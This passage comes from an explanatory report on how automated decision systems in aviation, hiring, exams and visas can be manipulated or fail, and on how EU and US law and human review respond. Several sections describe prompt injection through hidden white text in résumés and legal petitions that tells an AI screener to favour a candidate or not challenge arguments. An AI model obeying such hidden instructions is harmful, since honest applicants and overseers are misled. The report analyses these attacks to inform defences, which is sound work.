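Comparing a satellite position with the inertial system's position catches large errors more reliably than small ones. Suppose an inertial system can drift by 2 nautical miles an hour. After three hours without correction, the crew has to accept a difference of 6 miles as normal, so they would notice a false position 50 miles away but not one 4 miles away. An error of 4 miles rarely matters over an ocean, but it can matter a great deal near mountains. Radio beacons help because their errors don't grow with time. Some aircraft also use satellite data to correct the inertial system during the flight, so a false signal can corrupt the inertial position used to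 check it.

Receivers that use several satellite systems, such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, can also check one system against another. IATA expects these receivers to be more reliable but questions their cost and how well they would work with interference on all the frequencies.

IATA reports that interference has forced some aircraft to take other routes or land elsewhere. GAO attributes a 2022 incident near Dallas to spoofing and says it delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots there used ground beacons and radar guidance. These methods kept the aircraft safe but reduced how many could fly, as the manual procedures had done in the UK.

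A medical flight hit a mountainside in New Mexico before dawn on 14 May 2026, during a military exercise that jammed GPS signals but didn't spoof them, and all four people on board died. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that officials had warned pilots about the exercise in advance. When the crew had trouble, the controller gave them headings towards the airport and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so the controller let the jamming resume. Losing GPS may have contributed, but the crew had other ways to navigate. Investigators haven't yet determined the cause of the crash or explained why those other methods weren't enough, and their final report is due in 2027.

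### Where AI enters flight planning

In flight planning, airlines use AI mainly for advice. In 2021, Alaska Airlines began using Flyways, a program that predicts weather and traffic and suggests better routes. A dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, accepts or rejects each suggestion. Under US rules for scheduled airlines, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning the flight, so a program can't authorize a flight on its own.

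Researchers are working on AI that can assist with more aviation tasks. The agenda of a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) conference includes DARWIN, a project on digital assistants that reduce workload, and SynthAIR, which develops AI models for air traffic automation and simulation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that developers demonstrated AI systems for cockpits, safety work and certification in Cologne in September 2026.

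A program that suggests routes compares them with each other rather than with a fixed pass mark, so the error needed to change its suggestion depends on the gap between the best route and the next one. Suppose route A needs 21.0 tonnes of fuel and route B needs 21.4. A false wind forecast that adds 0.5 tonnes to A makes B look better. The airline wastes 0.4 tonnes of fuel, but the flight is still safe. A false input that hides a storm or a closed runway is much more serious, and a dispatcher who sees only the program's suggestion may have no reason to question it.

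Outsiders can't alter aviation data as easily as job applicants can alter their résumés. Official bodies issue most aviation forecasts and notices, so an attacker would have to deceive or break into one of those bodies. Flight plans are more open, because each operator writes its own. Position reports are the most exposed, since anyone with a suitable transmitter can interfere with them.

Pilots and dispatchers may have to read many notices for one flight, so summarising them is an obvious use for an LLM. The risk, as with summaries of visa files, is that the LLM leaves out a warning like the one about jamming in New Mexico and the crew plans a landing that depends on GPS. The dispatcher could catch the omission by comparing the summary with the original notices, but that takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

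The drone experiments with printed signs tested a related decision, where to land, but the model worked from camera images. To test a dispatcher's tool, researchers would have to falsify a forecast, notice or position, then count how often the suggested route changed and how often the dispatcher caught the false information. The dispatcher's detection rate matters as much as the number of changed routes because the dispatcher is the main safeguard.

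Replacing conventional software with AI could also change how the system fails. FPRSA-R stopped because its rules flagged a route as impossible. A model that always produces an answer might have given controllers a plausible but wrong route. Designers can guard against this by keeping a fixed rule outside the model, such as a check that every flight enters UK airspace before leaving it.

### Europe's rules for AI in aviation

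EASA divides AI into levels according to how much it does. Level 1 assists a person, and Level 2 cooperates with one. EASA explores Level 3 in the latest draft of its technical guidance, which also covers more kinds of AI, including systems that learn by trial and error. A tool that suggests a route for a dispatcher to approve would probably be Level 1 or Level 2, depending on how closely the dispatcher and the tool work together.

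The guidance is a step towards formal rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA calls the proposal a horizontal framework, meaning that it covers every aviation sector. It doesn't yet set separate requirements for cockpits, air traffic control or airline operations.

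According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA opened the proposal to public comment for three months and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each sector. In September 2026, Ryan described the agency as still moving towards sector-specific requirements. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which Waller presented for the agency, puts this rulemaking in a phase from 2024 to 2027. The proposals are not yet binding, but an airline choosing a planning tool can use them as a guide to what EASA will probably expect.

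FPRSA-R contained no AI, so rules for AI wouldn't have covered it. The ordinary rules did, but the UK regulator had chosen not to audit any of the software's upgrades because it saw no significant change in what the software did and judged that a failure wouldn't endanger aircraft. That judgment was correct, since no aircraft came to harm, but it left out the effect on passengers. The panel recommended that, when deciding which systems to audit, the regulator also consider how much traffic the airspace could still handle after a failure.

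## Legal duties and the worth of human review

The EU's AI Act will require some screening systems to withstand manipulated inputs and to let a person overrule them, but those duties don't start until December 2027. Until then, people who lose out because a screening system was manipulated or made a mistake must rely mostly on older data protection and anti-discrimination laws.

Employers, exam boards and governments also offer a simpler safeguard, which is to have a person check the result. Experiments suggest that human review works only under conditions that many screening systems don't meet.

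### Which fields the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists many of them by use. The European Commission's page *Employment* gives examples such as tools that rank CVs or score applicants' written answers. Its page *Education and vocational training* includes software that marks exams, decides admissions or monitors candidates for cheating. Its page *Migration, asylum and border control management* includes a system that uses nationality to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying.

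| Field | Position under the AI Act | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Exams and admissions | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Visas | High-risk if the system assesses a person or the evidence | 2 December 2027 |
| Cars and aircraft | Mostly left to their own safety rules | No direct application |
| Peer review | Not listed | No application |

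Putting a recruiter at the end of the process doesn't by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the classification depends mainly on whether the system materially influences the decision. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI* notes that companies outside the EU must also comply if they use a tool to assess candidates in the EU.

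Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task are exempt from the high-risk category. The Commission's examples include software that extracts and organises the information in CVs, and an AI system that writes neutral summaries of interviews for a visa file. Both are awkward examples, because hidden text enters a screening system through extraction and could distort a summary. The exemption depends on what the provider intends the software to do, even if an attacker could make it do something else. If the extraction software is part of a larger system that ranks candidates, the whole system should still count as high-risk, which is how the Commission treats a combined visa system.

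In that visa example, an AI system finds patterns in past overstays, and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named travellers. The Commission says that the rules engine isn't AI, but that the combination is high-risk. If officials wrote the rules themselves, without AI, the Act might not apply, even if applicants got the same ratings.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars and aircraft, and Articles 14 and 15 aren't among them. Similar requirements can apply to carmakers through vehicle rules and to aircraft manufacturers through the aviation rules that EASA is drafting. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the EU moved machinery to the same arrangement in 2026.

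Peer review isn't on the list. A rejected paper can damage a career, but a conference that scores papers isn't hiring or marking exams. If a university used an LLM to score a job candidate's papers, the hiring category would probably apply. Otherwise, authors and reviewers depend on the conferences' own rules.

### Why the dates moved

The duties for hiring, education and migration were due on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU published the final amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for these duties and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

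One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. Vendors therefore have no official standard yet for how much resistance to hidden text is enough.

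### What the software will have to withstand

Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it. This requirement should cover a screener that changes its answer because a file converter scrambled an honest résumé.

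These systems must also resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance.

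A hidden order to recommend a candidate seems to fit this description. A vendor could argue that the applicant wasn't "unauthorised", since the employer invited them to upload a file, but inviting someone to apply hardly gives them permission to change the score.

Data injection is a harder case, because a model that correctly reads a hidden list of skills makes no mistake in the ordinary sense. But the words aren't visible on the page, and a court could reasonably treat that as a vulnerability of the whole system. A false degree listed in visible text doesn't exploit that vulnerability, so Article 15 probably doesn't require the software to detect it.

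The article sets no maximum attack success rate. Providers must declare how accurate their system is, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to measure accuracy on manipulated files. A vendor could apparently declare 95% accuracy on unmanipulated résumés even if the model followed every hidden instruction in manipulated ones.

EU law also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased results become the input for later decisions. The nationality list in the UK's visa tool carried this risk, but the rule might not cover a list that officials update by hand.

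### What a reviewer must be able to do

Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. The article does not specifically require anyone to read the applications that the system rejected.

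Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts this duty mainly on the provider and pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter checks 20 files a day or 400. Article 26 does separately require employers, though, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

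The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty, which had required companies to make sure their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

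On 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on each result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would claim that it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score had been calculated.

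Suppose an employer receives 500 applications and a recruiter opens only the 20 that the software ranks highest. The ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 480 applicants, even though a person makes every job offer. The SCHUFA reasoning seems to fit their situation well.

The SCHUFA judgment fits a triage rating less well. Officers in Croydon granted nearly half of the visit applications that the UK's tool rated red, whereas the German court that referred the SCHUFA case said lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If officers refused 95% of red applications, the rating would be much more like SCHUFA's score. An applicant could still argue that a red rating has a significant effect by itself because it brings closer scrutiny, but the SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle that question.

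The case is clearer when a recruiter rejects everyone whom a fraud detector flags for hidden text, without looking at the evidence, because the flag is then in effect the decision. An applicant who found out about the flag could demand human review and contest the decision.

Employers' one good counterargument is that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated shortlisting to hire anyone. European data-protection authorities accept this in their guidelines on automated decisions, but the applicant still has the right to human intervention.

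Under the GDPR, real human involvement can mean that a decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Under the AI Act, however, a CV-ranking tool stays high-risk no matter how carefully a person reviews its results.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case tests whether a software vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his discrimination case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants with similar age-discrimination claims to join, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court also allowed claims under California law to continue.

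On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer made the decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

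That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who got the job have little reason to join a lawsuit. Nearly everyone who joins will report that they were rejected or never heard back, whether or not the software harmed them. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants succeeded with the feature on and with it off.

Someone who lost a place to a cheat would face the same difficulty, although the case isn't about manipulated résumés. They would need to know whether the software had scored their file and what would have happened without it, and the employer and the vendor hold those records.

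### What American states ask of employers

There is no federal law on AI in hiring, although general discrimination law applies to it. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give lower priority to cases about disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking procedure excludes a protected group more often. Some states and cities have added their own rules, which Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, summarises:

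| Place | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Annual independent bias audit and advance notice to candidates | July 2023 |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Notice of a tool's purpose, name and data | 1 October 2027 |

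Colorado's position is less clear. Its 2024 AI law required developers and employers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced that law in May 2026. Mills describes the old and new laws together, so employers should check the new text before assuming the same duty applies.

New York City penalizes each day of a violation separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, with $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29. But in December 2025 the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement had been ineffective.

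None of the duties Mills describes concerns manipulated applications. A bias audit would probably miss the manipulation, because it compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A screener that favoured anyone who added one hidden sentence could pass the audit if people in every group were equally likely to add it.

Defences against manipulation can also create legal risk. If a detector wrongly flags résumés from one country more often because a decorative template is popular there, rejecting everyone it flags could have a discriminatory effect. An employer should therefore check both the detector and the ranking tool for bias.

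### Who pays for a manipulated result

The applicant who cheats faces the most direct penalty. An employer can reject someone who lies about a qualification, whether the lie is visible or hidden in white text. A hidden instruction to the AI is less straightforward because it may contain no false statement about the applicant, but it is still an attempt to deceive. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* describes a case in Brazil in which a court fined two lawyers for using hidden white text in a petition to tell the court's AI system not to challenge their arguments. The court found the text, so the lawyers did not win the case by manipulation.

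An honest candidate who loses an interview to someone who cheated probably has no claim against the employer. Discrimination law protects people from unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age or race, which usually aren't the reason a candidate loses a place to a dishonest rival. The employer might have a claim against the vendor if the contract promised protection from hidden text. Mintz advises employers to ask vendors how they detect and defend against hidden text before buying their product.

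An employer that falsely accuses an applicant of cheating loses one candidate out of many, so the applicant bears most of the harm. In the EU, applicants can ask what data a company holds about them and have errors corrected. A lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, may lead to similar rights in the United States. According to Mills, the suit alleges that Eightfold's tools score applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law. That law lets people see and dispute reports that companies use to judge them. If it covers applicant scores, it might also cover a mistaken cheating flag.

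The Ohio Employer Law Blog advises employers who find an injection to stop the affected process, save the file and logs, and work out what the AI recommended or changed. These records could also help the applicant by showing that the text came from a template or a recruitment agency.

### People who follow biased advice

Mintz calls meaningful human review the single most important safeguard against manipulation and bias. Review works as a safeguard only if reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

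The researchers asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Participants saw a job description and five résumés. Four came from equally qualified men, two white and two of another race, whose names and memberships suggested their race. The fifth came from an unqualified candidate and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants worked without advice or with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real models.

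Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whichever group the AI favoured, so participants' own prejudices can't fully explain it. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor or unimportant, which suggests that a law that relies on awareness may be less effective.

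Having participants first take an implicit association test reduced the effect. The test measures how quickly a person links groups with ideas such as high or low status. Participants who took it were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. It isn't clear that the test would help against manipulated résumés, because it draws attention to race rather than to errors in the software.

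The study's design made the advice easy to follow. The candidates were equally qualified, so no choice was obviously wrong, and participants lost nothing by agreeing with the AI because they weren't hiring for their own company. The 90% figure therefore can't be applied to a recruiter who is advised to hire someone plainly unsuitable. But a small manipulation is most likely to change the result in close cases, where a reviewer also has the least reason to object.

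Professional recruiters can also rely too much on software. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 of them to assess job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters given the better AI made less accurate assessments than those given the worse one. They spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Human reviewers could therefore be less likely to catch a manipulated result when the screening model is nearly always right.

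### What the reviewer never sees

Even a careful reviewer can't correct the rejection of an applicant whose file they never see. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software shortlists 50, and five of those got there through hidden text. Even if a recruiter catches all five, the five honest applicants they displaced are still rejected unless the recruiter also reads applications that the software didn't shortlist.

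The same is true of people whom the software rejects by mistake. If it wrongly turned away 19 of the 950 applicants below the cut, reviewing the shortlist would find none of them. An employer who read a random sample of 50 rejected files would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Most of the 19 would still be rejected, but the employer would know that something was wrong. In Canada's visa system, by contrast, officers make every refusal, so the mistakes they can miss are wrongful approvals.

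Recruiters can also miss hidden text, because the PDF they open looks like an ordinary résumé with a high score. The mismatch may be obvious if the candidate is clearly unsuitable, but a recruiter can't tell from the page that something has changed the score of a candidate who is only slightly weaker than the next one. Mintz notes that some applicant tracking systems strip out formatting, which can expose the text. Showing the extracted text beside the original page would expose it more reliably, and reviewers should be able to see both before deciding whether to accuse anyone.

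The value of human review also depends on how much time the reviewer has. Reading 400 résumés at three minutes each takes 20 hours. An employer that gives a recruiter one afternoon can say that a person approved every result, but that person can't have read every file.

*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that just adding a person to oversee a system is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful results. It also warns against using that person to deflect blame from the system, and cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when the technology fails. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see oversight as a panacea.

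### When review caught mistakes

People sometimes recognise a wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a program's risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

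This is strong evidence because the decisions were real and the errors weren't planted for an experiment. Unlike many recruiters, the staff could compare the score with separate information about the call and the family. They weren't dealing with an opponent, though. A person who manipulates a file can try to make the visible part fit the false score.

When students appealed their year 12 essay marks in Estonia's school-leaving exam, a second look often raised the mark. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened in 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 appeals in 2024, or about 93 of 165 overall, even though two people had already marked the essays blind. But only about 1% of students appealed, presumably those with the best reasons to, so the success rate is weak evidence about the other essays.

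An appeal also depends on the student knowing their mark and thinking it is wrong. A job applicant who hears nothing has much less information on which to base a challenge. In Canada, the health scientist whose refusal letter described work she had never done could spot the error because the letter gave reasons.

Reviewers are more likely to form an independent opinion if they don't see the machine's answer first. New Zealand's exam markers work this way, and a recruiter could read a sample of résumés before looking at their scores. DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing cases where people overrule a system. If recruiters accept 2,000 recommendations in a row, the employer can add a few test files with known errors to find out whether they are really checking.
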